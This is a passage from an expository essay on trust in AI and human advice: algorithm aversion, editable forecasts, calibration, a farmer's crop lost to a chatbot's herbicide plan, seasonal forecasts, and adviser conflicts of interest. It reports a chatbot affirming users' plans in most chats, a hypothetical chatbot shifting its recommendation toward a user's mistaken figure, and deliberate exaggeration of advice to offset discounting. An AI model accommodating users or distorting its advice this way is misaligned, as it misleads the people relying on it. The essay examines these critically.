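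If people predictably discount advice, a designer could exaggerate it to compensate. If our farmer gives the tool's advice a weight of 0.3, the tool would have to recommend about 47 kg to bring him down to 140 kg. But a farmer who trusted the tool completely would then apply only about 47 kg, too little for his crop. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) derives the best exaggeration for an adviser who knows the judge's starting point and how much weight the judge will give to each source. In their experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri distorted one source's forecasts to offset another's errors, without telling participants. The average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 with undistorted advice, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out the possibility that the distortion had no benefit.

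### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones for a task that paid for accuracy. Most people who knew nothing of the algorithm's record chose it. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the human forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform them. By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

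The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the 2015 study, choosing the algorithm meant giving up any say in the forecast, and people became averse to it after seeing it make errors. In a judge-adviser experiment, people can give an algorithm as much or as little weight as they like. The same person could give an algorithm a weight of 0.5 and a human adviser 0.4, and still refuse to let the algorithm make the whole decision.

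Whether people prefer AI or a human also depends on the kind of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual, and that otherwise they prefer a human. According to MIT Sloan, the supporting meta-analysis covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, and people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. Coders rated each study's task for AI's perceived capability and the need for personalisation. The analysis therefore shows that the theory fits the differences between studies well, but it is weaker evidence of what individual participants thought.

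Averaged over all contexts, the aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If responses follow a normal curve, a random person responding to a human would be more favourable than one responding to AI about 56% of the time. They also argue that consumers' resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

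### Tests with language models

Recent experiments mostly find little aversion to advice from chatbots. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, told participants that either economists or AI chatbots had written five answers to economics questions, and asked them to mark each one correct or incorrect. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to economists. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* cites accumulating evidence that people use advice from artificial and human advisers to the same extent.

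Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment shows how easily a ranking of advisers can change. Sixty-nine people forecast figures for an imaginary city, such as the number of grant applications. The researchers set all the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from a company-style AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

| Presented as | Average weight of advice | Weight fitted to all responses together |
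|---|---|---|
| Company-style ("enterprise") AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The human expert had the most influence by the first measure, and the enterprise AI had the most by the second, which gives more weight to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first forecast. Neither ranking is good evidence of which source had more influence, because the margins of error overlap heavily and each source came with different tasks.

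When people must first fetch the advice, its influence also depends on how often they do so. In later rounds, participants had to type a code within seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 never obtained it. If a quarter of people consult an adviser and give its advice a weight of 0.4, the average decision moves only a tenth of the way toward the advice. A small nuisance, like the log-on sequence that annoyed SIRATAC's users, can matter more than any difference in trust.

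Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested live conversations. Participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and differences of that size could easily be chance. (Only 64% of those who talked to a person believed that they had, but the donation results were the same among those who did.)

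One reason may be that the chatbot didn't push very hard. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it named a figure in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated the user's point of view. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

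The weight of advice treats the advice as fixed, so it can't account for an adviser that adjusts its recommendation towards the person's own estimate. Imagine a chatbot that would have recommended 140 kg of nitrogen but suggests 165 after the farmer mentions his plan for 180. If he accepts 165, his weight of advice is 1, which means he has adopted the advice in full. But he has moved by only 15 kg, barely more than the 12 kg he moved when he gave the tool a weight of 0.3. The chatbot's figure has also shifted towards his mistaken one, so its agreement is weaker evidence that he is right than he might suppose.

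### What farmers and crop advisers say they want

Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024 for *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*. The survey described a human adviser and an AI tool that both gave advice on spraying wheat with fungicide, needed the same data and took the same time. Each had a past success rate of 85%, 90% or 95%, which was how often its advice had left farmers better off than their previous practice. Each farmer answered three versions with different rates, using a slider that started at zero to show how much they would pay. A farmer who cared only about success would offer the same amount for the adviser and the tool when their rates were equal.

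Most farmers would have paid more for the human adviser than for the AI tool. The researchers' later paper, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (2025), calculates that the tool would have to outperform the adviser by 11–30% for most farmers to value the two equally. If both performed equally well, the tool would have to cost 21–56% less for farmers to prefer it.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The largest difference in success rates that any farmer saw in the survey was 95% against 85%, an advantage of about 12%. If the 11–30% refers to these success rates, most of that range is larger than any difference the farmers considered, and a tool 30% better than an adviser who succeeds 85% of the time would have to succeed more than 100% of the time. Massfeller and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody actually paid for advice. The link they report between anxiety about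 AI and lower offers for the tool is weaker evidence than it looks, because they estimated anxiety partly from the offers themselves.

Some farmers may also have had sensible reasons for their answers. Most said their human adviser had served them well over the past five years, but their experience with earlier, non-AI tools had been rather bad. Someone with that history might not believe a survey's claim that an AI tool has a 95% success rate. Massfeller and colleagues also suggest that farmers fear a tool won't account for what is unusual about their land. That would fit the theory about personalisation, since farmers who think their land is unusual will want advice tailored to it.

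The University of Vermont describes a larger study from 2026, led by Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech, of more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America. In a choice experiment, the advisers chose between AI decision support tools that varied in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, data requirements and who owned the data, so that researchers could work out what they would give up to get each feature. The tool's cost and control of the data had some of the strongest effects on their choices. Many advisers preferred a tool that used satellite data and needed little typing to a more accurate one that required extensive data from the farm.

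The advisers also wanted to be able to edit a tool's recommendations and check them in the field. The university doesn't list editing among the features varied in the experiment, so it is hard to say how much accuracy or money the advisers would give up for it. They also have a personal interest in being able to edit, because they might not be needed if nobody had to correct the tool's recommendations.

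### Does letting people edit advice make them use it?

People are more willing to use a model's forecasts when they can change them. The best-known evidence comes from the test-score experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to use it or rely on their own forecasts. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the twenty forecasts.

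People needed only a little freedom to adjust the model before more of them would choose it. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they could not change it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to ten percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by up to two. Those with the two-percentile limit adjusted it by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but don't much care how much. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also lists a desire for agency among the causes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern with chatbots when 121 people chose among three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. They rejected all three in 12% of choices when they would only consult the adviser, but in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

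The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, permission to edit raised the share of people who used an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who used another person's from 21% to 41%. Being allowed to edit seems to make people more willing to commit to any imperfect source.

Later studies give less reason for confidence. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, a replication, only partly confirmed the effect and reported problems reproducing it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between an algorithm's predictions and those of an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and letting them adjust the recommendations raised this by only seven percentage points. It also made their decisions less accurate,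 because they were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations.

Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who could edit the model did better than people who couldn't. A rough calculation shows how both results can be right. In their third experiment, people who made their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who left the model alone were off by 18.2, those who edited it freely by 20.3, and those who could edit by up to ten percentiles by 17.9. (People chose their own method, so these groups may differ in other ways.) If 47% of people would use a model they can't edit and 70% would use one they can, roughly as in the second experiment, the average error is 21.5 both without editing and with free editing, because free editing attracts more users but their edits cancel the gain. With limited editing, the average error is 19.9.

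This makes editable advice a better idea for a farmer than for an appointed reviewer. The farmer might otherwise leave the tool unused, so getting him to consult it can be worth a few bad edits. A reviewer receives the recommendation anyway, so free editing would only raise the error from 18.2 to 20.3, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. Their participants had no such information, because they and the model used the same nine facts about each student.

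## How trust rises and falls with experience

Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens (2025), in *Try before you buy*, tested whether experience with farming advice changes how much farmers in Nigeria will pay for it. In their randomised trial, some farmers received two years of free, tailored advice through a digital decision support tool. Farmers without that experience were willing to pay about $1–2 a year for various kinds of advice. Those with it were willing to pay 19–85% more, which still did not cover the cost of delivering the advice. Because the trial was randomised, the difference is unlikely to reflect keener farmers seeking the advice out. But it doesn't show that the farmers judged the tool's accuracy well, since people may also value something more once they are used to it.

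### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when it is too complex for them to understand completely. They also set out what it would mean for trust to follow experience properly, describing how well trust can match what the machine can do.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's reliability. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. If a tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and a farmer's confidence in it falls only from 90% to 85%, his trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right parts of the machine's work, or trusts it at the right times. A farmer might trust a chatbot's advice on fertiliser but not on herbicides, or stop trusting it for a while after the company replaces the underlying model.

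Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be dangerous. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about fertiliser and 70% of the time about herbicides, and a farmer asks five fertiliser questions for every herbicide question. The chatbot is right about 91% of the time overall. If the farmer assumes every answer has a 91% chance of being right, his trust matches its average accuracy, but he is far too confident in its herbicide answers.

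Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust: how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its makers intended it to do. A track record is evidence only of performance, so a person who knows nothing about how the machine produces its answers cannot easily predict where it will stop performing well.

### The sesame field in Chuzhou

The farmer who lost his sesame crop had been getting good advice from the AI for a long time. The fullest early account is *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Litchi News report that the Guangdong newspaper 新快报 reprinted on 1 August. Wu, who is 67, had come across the AI software more than a year earlier. At first he only half believed it, but he asked it about everything, including when to apply pesticide and fertiliser, and found its answers fairly thorough. Over time he came to follow it completely.

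On 10 July 2026, Wu asked the chatbot a question, and it produced a full plan for spraying his sesame by drone against weeds and insects. The plan included two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, and two insecticides. Wu sprayed 150 mu, about 25 acres. The next day both the weeds and the sesame were dying, and the sesame was dying faster. When Wu confronted the chatbot, it identified fomesafen as the cause.

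Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant, as TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) notes. A local pesticide dealer said nobody should spray it on sesame. An agricultural technician said farmers can use it around some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds, because spraying the whole field would certainly kill the crop. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports a loss of about 31.5 million won, a little over $20,000.

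Wu said that a line telling him to be careful would have prevented the loss. The reporter found one in small print at the top of the conversation, warning that AI-generated content might contain errors and needed checking, but Wu said he had never noticed it. The company's customer service replied that the software had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. It said staff would try to find which source was responsible.

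百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the chatbot as Doubao, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists the product as not publicly confirmed. The many later reports add little independent evidence, since several trace back to Litchi News. But the outlet's reporter read the conversation, so the evidence for what the chatbot recommended doesn't depend on Wu's memory.

The case shows how trust can grow without being tied to a particular kind of advice. If advice about when to fertilise is a week out, the crop may yield slightly less and the farmer will probably never know. So most of the advice he had followed had caused no visible disaster, but some of it may have been wrong. A mistake with a herbicide sprayed over a growing crop is much more serious, because the wrong chemical kills the crop as well as the weeds and the farmer can't undo it.

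A developer can reduce this danger by giving people something besides past performance to rely on. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes a Chinese crop-protection model that checks every chemical against the national pesticide register, including bans, approved crops and dosage limits, before it presents a recommendation. If the register is accurate and the software identifies the crop correctly, the check should keep a soybean herbicide off a sesame field, regardless of why the model suggested it.

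### What a run of good advice can prove

Suppose an adviser has been right thirty times in a row. If it fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. So an adviser that is wrong nearly one time in ten would still produce thirty successes in a row one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the record is compatible with any failure rate up to about 9.5%.

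| Successes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 365 | 0.8% |

The best guess is lower than the upper limit. After thirty successes, someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of a failure next time at 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the upper limit still matters when a single failure can ruin a harvest.

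Wu probably had far more than thirty answers to go on, since The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that he came to ask for advice daily. If he had asked one question a day for a year and every answer had been right, he would have had good reason to think the overall failure rate was below 1%. But if only five of those questions had been about spraying herbicide over a growing crop, his record would still have been compatible with a 45% failure rate on such questions. If none had been, he would have had almost no evidence about them.

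Even a good record on the right kind of question may not justify skipping a check. Suppose a wrong herbicide would cost Wu $20,000, while calling someone who knew the chemicals would take $10 worth of his time and reliably catch the mistake. The call is worth making whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 2,000. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot's failure rate was below that, he would need about 6,000 consecutive successes on similar questions, which is more than any farmer will ever collect. Anhui has an agricultural helpline, whose staff told reporters after the loss that farmers shouldn't treat an algorithm as their only expert.

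### Zimbabwe's drought forecast of 1997

Seasonal climate forecasts show how farmers' trust changes over a longer period, when the forecasts' track record builds up very slowly. These forecasts use patterns such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, to estimate rainfall months ahead. In an article published by Tudor Rose, Anthony Patt describes how southern African forecasters met in Zimbabwe in September 1997 to agree on their first joint forecast. For the important rains of January to March, they gave Zimbabwe a 50% chance of below-normal rain, 35% of near-normal and 15% of above-normal.

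The media reported the "mother of all El Niños" and warned of catastrophic crop failures. According to Patt, many farmers thought the forecast meant no rain at all. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their fields, some by choice and others because they could not get credit. Rainfall was near normal, and the weather service faced widespread criticism for misleading people into growing less food.

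The season was very weak evidence against the forecasters, who had given near-normal rain a 35% chance. By convention, each of the three categories covers about a third of past years, so someone with no forecast would have given near-normal rain a 33% chance. A 50% chance of poor rain also doesn't imply that farmers should leave fields empty. *ZIMBABWE (17 November)*, a crop report from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), mentions advice to plant early and use drought-resistant seed, which is different from planting less.

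How much the forecast reduced planting is uncertain. FAO's next report, *ZIMBABWE (11 February)*, attributes the decline to late rains as well as repeated drought warnings. Phillips, Makaudze and Unganai (2001), in *Current and potential use of climate forecasts for resource-poor farmers in Zimbabwe*, surveyed farmers that season and found that most did not act on the expectation of a dry year. Almost all had traditional forecasts, which generally agreed with the official one. The "many" farmers Patt describes may therefore have been a minority. A bank can also force a farmer to plant less by refusing him credit, whatever he thinks of the forecast, and he may then blame the forecasters even though he did not choose to plant less.

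A farmer can hardly learn from experience whether a forecaster like this deserves trust. Suppose the category the forecasters call most likely comes up half the time, while a worthless forecast would be right a third of the time. The farmer would need to count hits and misses for something like fifty seasons to tell the two apart reliably. A chatbot user can collect fifty answers in a week but may not find out how many were right.

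### How a Brazilian forecaster lost its public

In Ceará, a dry state in north-east Brazil, farmers' trust in the state forecasting agency, Funceme, rose too far and then collapsed. *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, by Lemos, Nelson and colleagues, dates the peak to 1992, when Funceme forecast drought and the governor toured the countryside vouching for the agency. A popular account held that grain output that year reached 80% of average, compared with 15% in the 1987 drought, when there was no forecast. Official data put the figures at 61% and 36%. The forecast may still have helped, but the success that made the agency famous was much smaller than people believed.

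The following year, the agency predicted that the drought would end, and the state had one of its driest seasons on record. The agency's president left soon afterwards. In 1997 the agency forecast below-average, unevenly distributed rain. When rain came early in the season, the agency was harshly criticized for being wrong. By mid-season the rain had stopped and the forecast had proved right, but the public still remembered it as a mistake.

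By then, farmers had another reason to resent the forecasts. A state programme released seed only when Funceme's data showed suitable conditions, and banks used Funceme's forecasts to decide on loans. In 1997 some districts didn't receive the seed until April, when the planting season was essentially over. The programme relied mainly on Funceme's estimates of soil moisture, but farmers blamed the seasonal forecast. Bank managers and farm advisers admitted to researchers that they had cited the forecast when refusing credit and seed. That year, after a bank refused them loans, farmers in the town of Tauá carried a coffin bearing Funceme's name into the central square.

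When Lemos and colleagues surveyed 484 rural households in 1998, 75% knew of the agency's work but only 6% believed its forecasts. Farmers often said they expected the opposite of whatever it predicted. The survey can't separate the effect of missed forecasts from that of anger over seed and credit, and no earlier survey shows how far belief had fallen. Disbelief may also have done many farmers little harm, since most lacked the other crops or irrigation they needed to respond even to a perfect forecast.

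Lemos and colleagues found that the public expected a scientific agency to be right every time but was more forgiving of local "rain prophets", who predict the season from signs in nature. The agency had encouraged this by publicly insisting that its science was superior.

### Why one error can outweigh many successes

People can rationally lose trust much faster than they gained it. Suppose a farmer thinks an adviser is either good, and wrong 1% of the time, or poor, and wrong 20% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, because even a poor adviser is usually right. A failure multiplies those odds by 0.01/0.20, or one twentieth, so the adviser would need about 14 more successes to restore them.

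The same reasoning gives a different answer for a seasonal forecaster. Suppose the farmer wants to know whether the category the forecaster favours comes up half the time, as claimed, or only a third of the time, as it would by luck. A hit multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 and a miss multiplies them by 0.75, so one hit more than makes up for one miss. The farmers who gave up on Funceme after a missed forecast were reacting sensibly if the agency had promised to be nearly always right, but not if it had promised modest accuracy. Part of the damage therefore came from the expectations that the agency and the media had created.

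People also notice failures more easily than successes. A farmer whose crop dies knows something went wrong, but he may not realize when good advice has saved him from a bad choice. Algorithm aversion can make people judge a machine's mistakes even more harshly.

But people who lose trust in an adviser don't always stop relying on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that only one, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. Participants' stated trust fell modestly, and their reliance fell by even less. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that staff who complain about an AI system after a visible failure may not have begun to check it more carefully.

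The farmers in Ceará had rain prophets and their own judgment to fall back on. People with no convenient alternative may keep using an adviser they no longer trust much. Others may attribute the failure to a temporary fault, and Fike and colleagues suggest that this can make people slower to withdraw from a system.

### What can restore trust

According to Fike and colleagues, rebuilding trust may require things that building it did not, such as an apology or an explanation of the error. Further successes may not be enough, particularly for a seasonal forecaster that gets one chance a year to succeed.

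Ceará's government eventually stopped tying seed and credit to the forecasts, so that farmers could make their own planting decisions. Funceme began to train farm advisers to explain the forecasts. These changes removed a real grievance, but complaints continued. CASTAC's *Making Forecasts Work* (2023), an account of fieldwork in the state, quotes a woman who said in 2022 that the forecasts worked in other districts but not in hers. Funceme issues forecasts for large regions, and she judged them by whether rain fell where she lived. *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households* (Grey, 2019) likewise reports that some households in Zimbabwe considered seasonal forecasts unreliable and hard to understand.

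*Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) reports the most detailed test of a remedy. From 2000 to 2004, the researchers held yearly workshops in four Zimbabwean farming communities, inviting about 50 farmers to each. The farmers first reviewed the previous season's forecast, the actual rainfall and which crops had done best. They then presented their own traditional signs for the coming season. After that, the researchers presented the new official forecast, answered questions about it and compared it with the farmers' signs. They used local rainfall records to discuss what the probabilities meant in amounts of rain, and farm advisers suggested seed varieties and planting dates.

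The researchers later surveyed 495 households, including some that had not attended, and compared each farmer's estimated harvest with their past yields. Patt's article for Tudor Rose gives the results.

| Season | Advantage of farmers who said they had used the forecast | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03, a dry year | 3.6% | Not significant |
| 2003–04, a near-normal year | 18.7% | Significant at 90% confidence |
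| Both years together | 9.4% | Significant at 95% confidence |

Comparing farmers with their own past helps remove lasting differences in skill and soil. But farmers chose whether to use the forecast, and those who did may have been the ones with money for better seed that year. Farmers also estimated their own yields. The 9.4% is encouraging, but a trial that assigned forecasts at random would provide stronger evidence.

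The workshops seemed to make farmers much more likely to use the forecast. Most attendees said it had changed their decisions, compared with roughly 10% of farmers who had only heard it elsewhere. This comparison covers only two of the four communities, because attendees in the other two were unusually good farmers. Attendees also said that being able to ask questions gave them more confidence in the forecast, including when they heard it on the radio.

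The design can't show which part of the workshop mattered. Reviewing last year's forecast seems a sensible way to start, since it holds the forecaster accountable for its record and can show farmers that a forecast isn't necessarily wrong when a less likely outcome occurs. But the practical advice on seeds may have affected what people planted more than any change in trust did.

### Whether it helps to state uncertainty

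An adviser might avoid some loss of trust by saying in advance how likely its advice is to be wrong. Zimbabwe's forecasters did this in 1997, but many listeners still took the forecast as certain. Funceme had a similar problem with headlines that reported its probabilities as certain rain or drought. In 2023 its president compared the forecast to a pizza that was half above-average rain, 40% average rain and 10% below-average rain. Someone who spun the pizza and took a slice could get any of the three.

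Farmers can use probabilities after some practice. Patt's Tudor Rose article describes how he and his colleagues had almost 100 subsistence farmers bet on a modified roulette wheel before the workshops. In one game, red and green were equally likely, but green paid three Zimbabwe dollars and red only two, so the best strategy was to bet on green every time. Almost everyone placed some bets on red in the first five rounds, but almost half bet only on green in five more rounds at the end of the session.

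In another game, a bet on maize paid five dollars if the wheel landed on good rain and nothing if it landed on drought. Millet paid three dollars for good rain and two for drought. Maize was the better bet only when the chance of good rain was above 50%. Farmers changed their bets as the researchers changed the odds, which suggests that the misunderstanding of 1997 did not come from an inability to reason about chance. But they saw the result of each bet immediately, whereas the outcome of a seasonal forecast isn't known for months.

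The small print above Wu's conversation also expressed uncertainty, but the same warning applied to both the spraying plan and the fertiliser advice. Even if Wu had read it, he could not have learned from it that the spraying plan was riskier. When every answer carries a warning and nearly all the answers turn out fine, people have good reason to stop reading the warning.

A more useful system would vary its stated confidence. Suppose two chatbots each give 100 answers and get 90 right, and a reviewer has time to check 20. The first chatbot states 90% confidence in every answer. The second states 99% confidence in 80 answers and 54% in the other 20, and is right about that often in each group.

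| | Same confidence for every answer | Confidence that varies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 90 | 90 |
| Which 20 answers the reviewer checks | Chosen at random | The 20 with the lowest confidence |
| Wrong answers among those checked, on average | 2 | 9.2 |
| Wrong answers left unchecked, on average | 8 | 0.8 |

Both chatbots are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the reviewer decide which answers to check. If its stated confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the reviewer would do no better than choosing at random, and might feel safer about the 80 unchecked answers.

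Fike and colleagues recommend testing how people act on displays of confidence, as well as how credible they find them. None of the six studies they reviewed had formally analysed whether people's trust matched the system's performance over time. Researchers running such a test would need to tell participants which answers were wrong, or run it long enough for them to find out. Wu learned within a day that his chatbot had been wrong about fomesafen, but he may never learn whether its fertiliser advice was good.

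## Relying on an adviser whose advice cannot be checked

Suppose one agronomist recommends a fungicide only in the three seasons out of ten when disease would otherwise strike, and another recommends it every season. If the fungicide works, both clients have ten healthy harvests. The second client has paid for seven unnecessary treatments, but he cannot tell that from his own fields.

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. A farmer can see a tractor's size before buying it and learn how much fuel it burns afterward. Some bad advice also becomes obvious with use, as the chatbot's herbicide plan did in Wu's sesame field. But advice to spray needlessly is a credence good, because the farmer who follows it never sees the same field unsprayed.

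### Why farmers leave decisions to an agronomist

The average farm in North Dakota covers about 620 hectares, a lot of ground for one person to search for insects, and growers tend to know less than advisers about identifying pests. So it can be sensible for growers to leave technical decisions to an agronomist. Several British advisers whom Rose and colleagues interviewed said their clients did this.

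*Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture* (Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer, 2025) gives further reasons why farmers rely on advisers. California licenses pest control advisers and requires a written recommendation from one before anyone applies certain high-risk pesticides. Spraying contractors generally want a recommendation for any job, to protect themselves from liability. The recommendation is therefore useful to a farmer whether or not the advice is good, much like the fertiliser software that British farmers kept for the inspectors.

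Advisers told the researchers that their business depends on long relationships built on trust, and that an adviser who wastes a farmer's money or lets pests damage the crop will lose that client. In ten years of records, farmers rarely switched types of adviser. They may have been satisfied, or had no way of knowing that someone else would have served them better.

Money also limits farmers' choice of adviser. *Factors associated with farmers' use of fee for service advisors* (2021) cites Ingram (2008) and Sutherland and colleagues (2013), among others, on the concern that when governments privatise farm advice, farmers who can't afford an adviser will rely on "free" advice from companies that sell farm supplies.

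Reputation gives an adviser a reason to avoid failures that clients can see, but it does much less to prevent waste. Suppose a spray costs $40 a hectare and prevents an outbreak that would cost $800 a hectare. The spray is worth applying when the chance of an outbreak is above 5%. At a chance of 2%, spraying 100 hectares costs $4,000 and prevents average losses of only $1,600. But the adviser doesn't pay for the spray, and a client who loses a crop may fire him, so he has a reason to recommend it anyway. The client then sees a clean field and thinks well of him.

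### Whether advisers who sell pesticides recommend more of them

In California, sales advisers work for chemical retailers. They inspect fields and make recommendations for free, and earn commission on what they sell. Independent advisers charge a flat fee per hectare and sell no chemicals. Many people assume that commissions lead to pesticide overuse, and legislators considered separating advising from selling by law as early as 1971. A survey from the 1970s seemed to support this assumption. Citrus and cotton growers with sales advisers spent twice as much on pesticides as those with independent advisers, though the gap appeared to be closing.

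Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer tested the assumption on a much larger scale. They linked the state's records of pesticide applications from 2012 to 2021 with records of who advised each farm. This gave them 592,068 cases, each covering one crop in one field in one year. They compared pesticide use under different types of adviser, adjusting for crop, county, year, field size, farm size, and whether the field was organic.

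Farmers with sales advisers used slightly less pesticide than farmers with independent advisers. The researchers also compared the two groups on three measures of pesticide use for each of the ten most common crops. Use was higher among farmers with independent advisers in 11 of these 30 comparisons, higher among those with sales advisers in three, and not clearly different in 16.

One explanation is that commissions depend on profit, and retailers make little profit on pesticides. They make more on adjuvants, which are additives that help a spray spread or stick. Farmers with sales advisers did use more adjuvant products per application, though not a greater total quantity. This is a hint that advisers respond to commissions when the commissions are large enough.

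Farms that employed their own full-time adviser used the most insecticide and fungicide, but less weedkiller than farms with sales or independent advisers. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer suggest that fear of outbreaks drives the difference, because insects and diseases can spread explosively, while weeds are easy to see and spread slowly. A staff adviser who is blamed for an outbreak can lose their whole income, while other advisers might lose one client among several. However, staff who see the same fields every day may also find more insects and disease that need treating. The data include neither pest numbers nor yields, so we can't tell from them whose advice was best.

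By contrast, in a Swiss survey of 733 fruit growers fighting an invasive fruit fly, those who got their advice from public services were 9–10% more likely to use preventive measures such as nets. Those who got it from private services with ties to pesticide companies were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for other grower characteristics. But growers chose their own advisers, and those who already preferred chemicals may have gone to companies that sell them.

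Both findings could be right. The Swiss survey asked what kind of protection growers used, while the Californian records cover only chemicals. If a Californian adviser persuaded a grower to put up nets, the effect would show in the records only if the grower then sprayed less. A field that received no reportable chemicals all year would not appear. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer don't expect these missing fields to favour one type of adviser, but if independent advisers more often kept a field free of chemicals altogether, those successes would be missing from the data.

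To remove the conflict, France barred companies that sold pesticides from advising farmers on their use from 2021, but a 2025 law relaxed this rule for distributors. Given the Californian results, separating the roles may reduce pesticide use less than its supporters hope, especially if the new advisers are just as afraid of outbreaks. Farmers who relied on free advice also have to find another source or pay for one.

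Software can make the adviser's interests harder to see. *Can AI help agricultural sales reps earn farmers' trust* (Holmes, 2026) describes Caspario, a French start-up that supplies distributors' sales representatives with AI recommendations to use with farmers. The company wants to strengthen the personal relationship between representatives and farmers, but a farmer who has spent years learning how far to trust a representative has learned little about the software behind the latest recommendation.

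### Guarantees that pay when advice fails

An adviser could offer to pay if a recommendation fails. An adviser who expects to be wrong often could not afford to make this offer, so it may give people a reason to trust the advice. How strong that reason is depends on which failures the guarantee covers.

An adviser's promise to cover losses from outbreaks protects the farmer from the cost of a ruined crop, but gives the adviser another reason to recommend treatments that aren't worth their price. At a 2% risk of an $800 loss, the $40 spray isn't worth buying. But the adviser would pay an average of $16 a hectare after advising against spraying, and nothing after recommending it.

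The adviser's interests would match the farmer's better if the adviser paid for the chemicals. A company might charge a fixed price per hectare for pest protection, buy the sprays itself and compensate the farmer for any outbreak. It would then save money by spraying only when the risk was above 5%. The farmer would no longer need to know whether each spray was necessary, although he would still have to trust the company to compensate him.

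Companies will also dispute whose fault a failure was. *Artificial intelligence in farming* (Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) discusses an AI system that tells farmers when to apply fungicide and how much to use. If an inspector finds residue on the harvested crop, the advice may have been wrong, or the farmer may have sprayed too late. A farmer can identify the consultant who advised him, but an AI recommendation may combine software and data from many companies, and Gardezi and colleagues point out that it can be very hard to tell which part caused the harm. After Wu lost his sesame, the chatbot company's customer service could only offer to look for the source of the bad information.

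### Officers who check AI advice in Ghana

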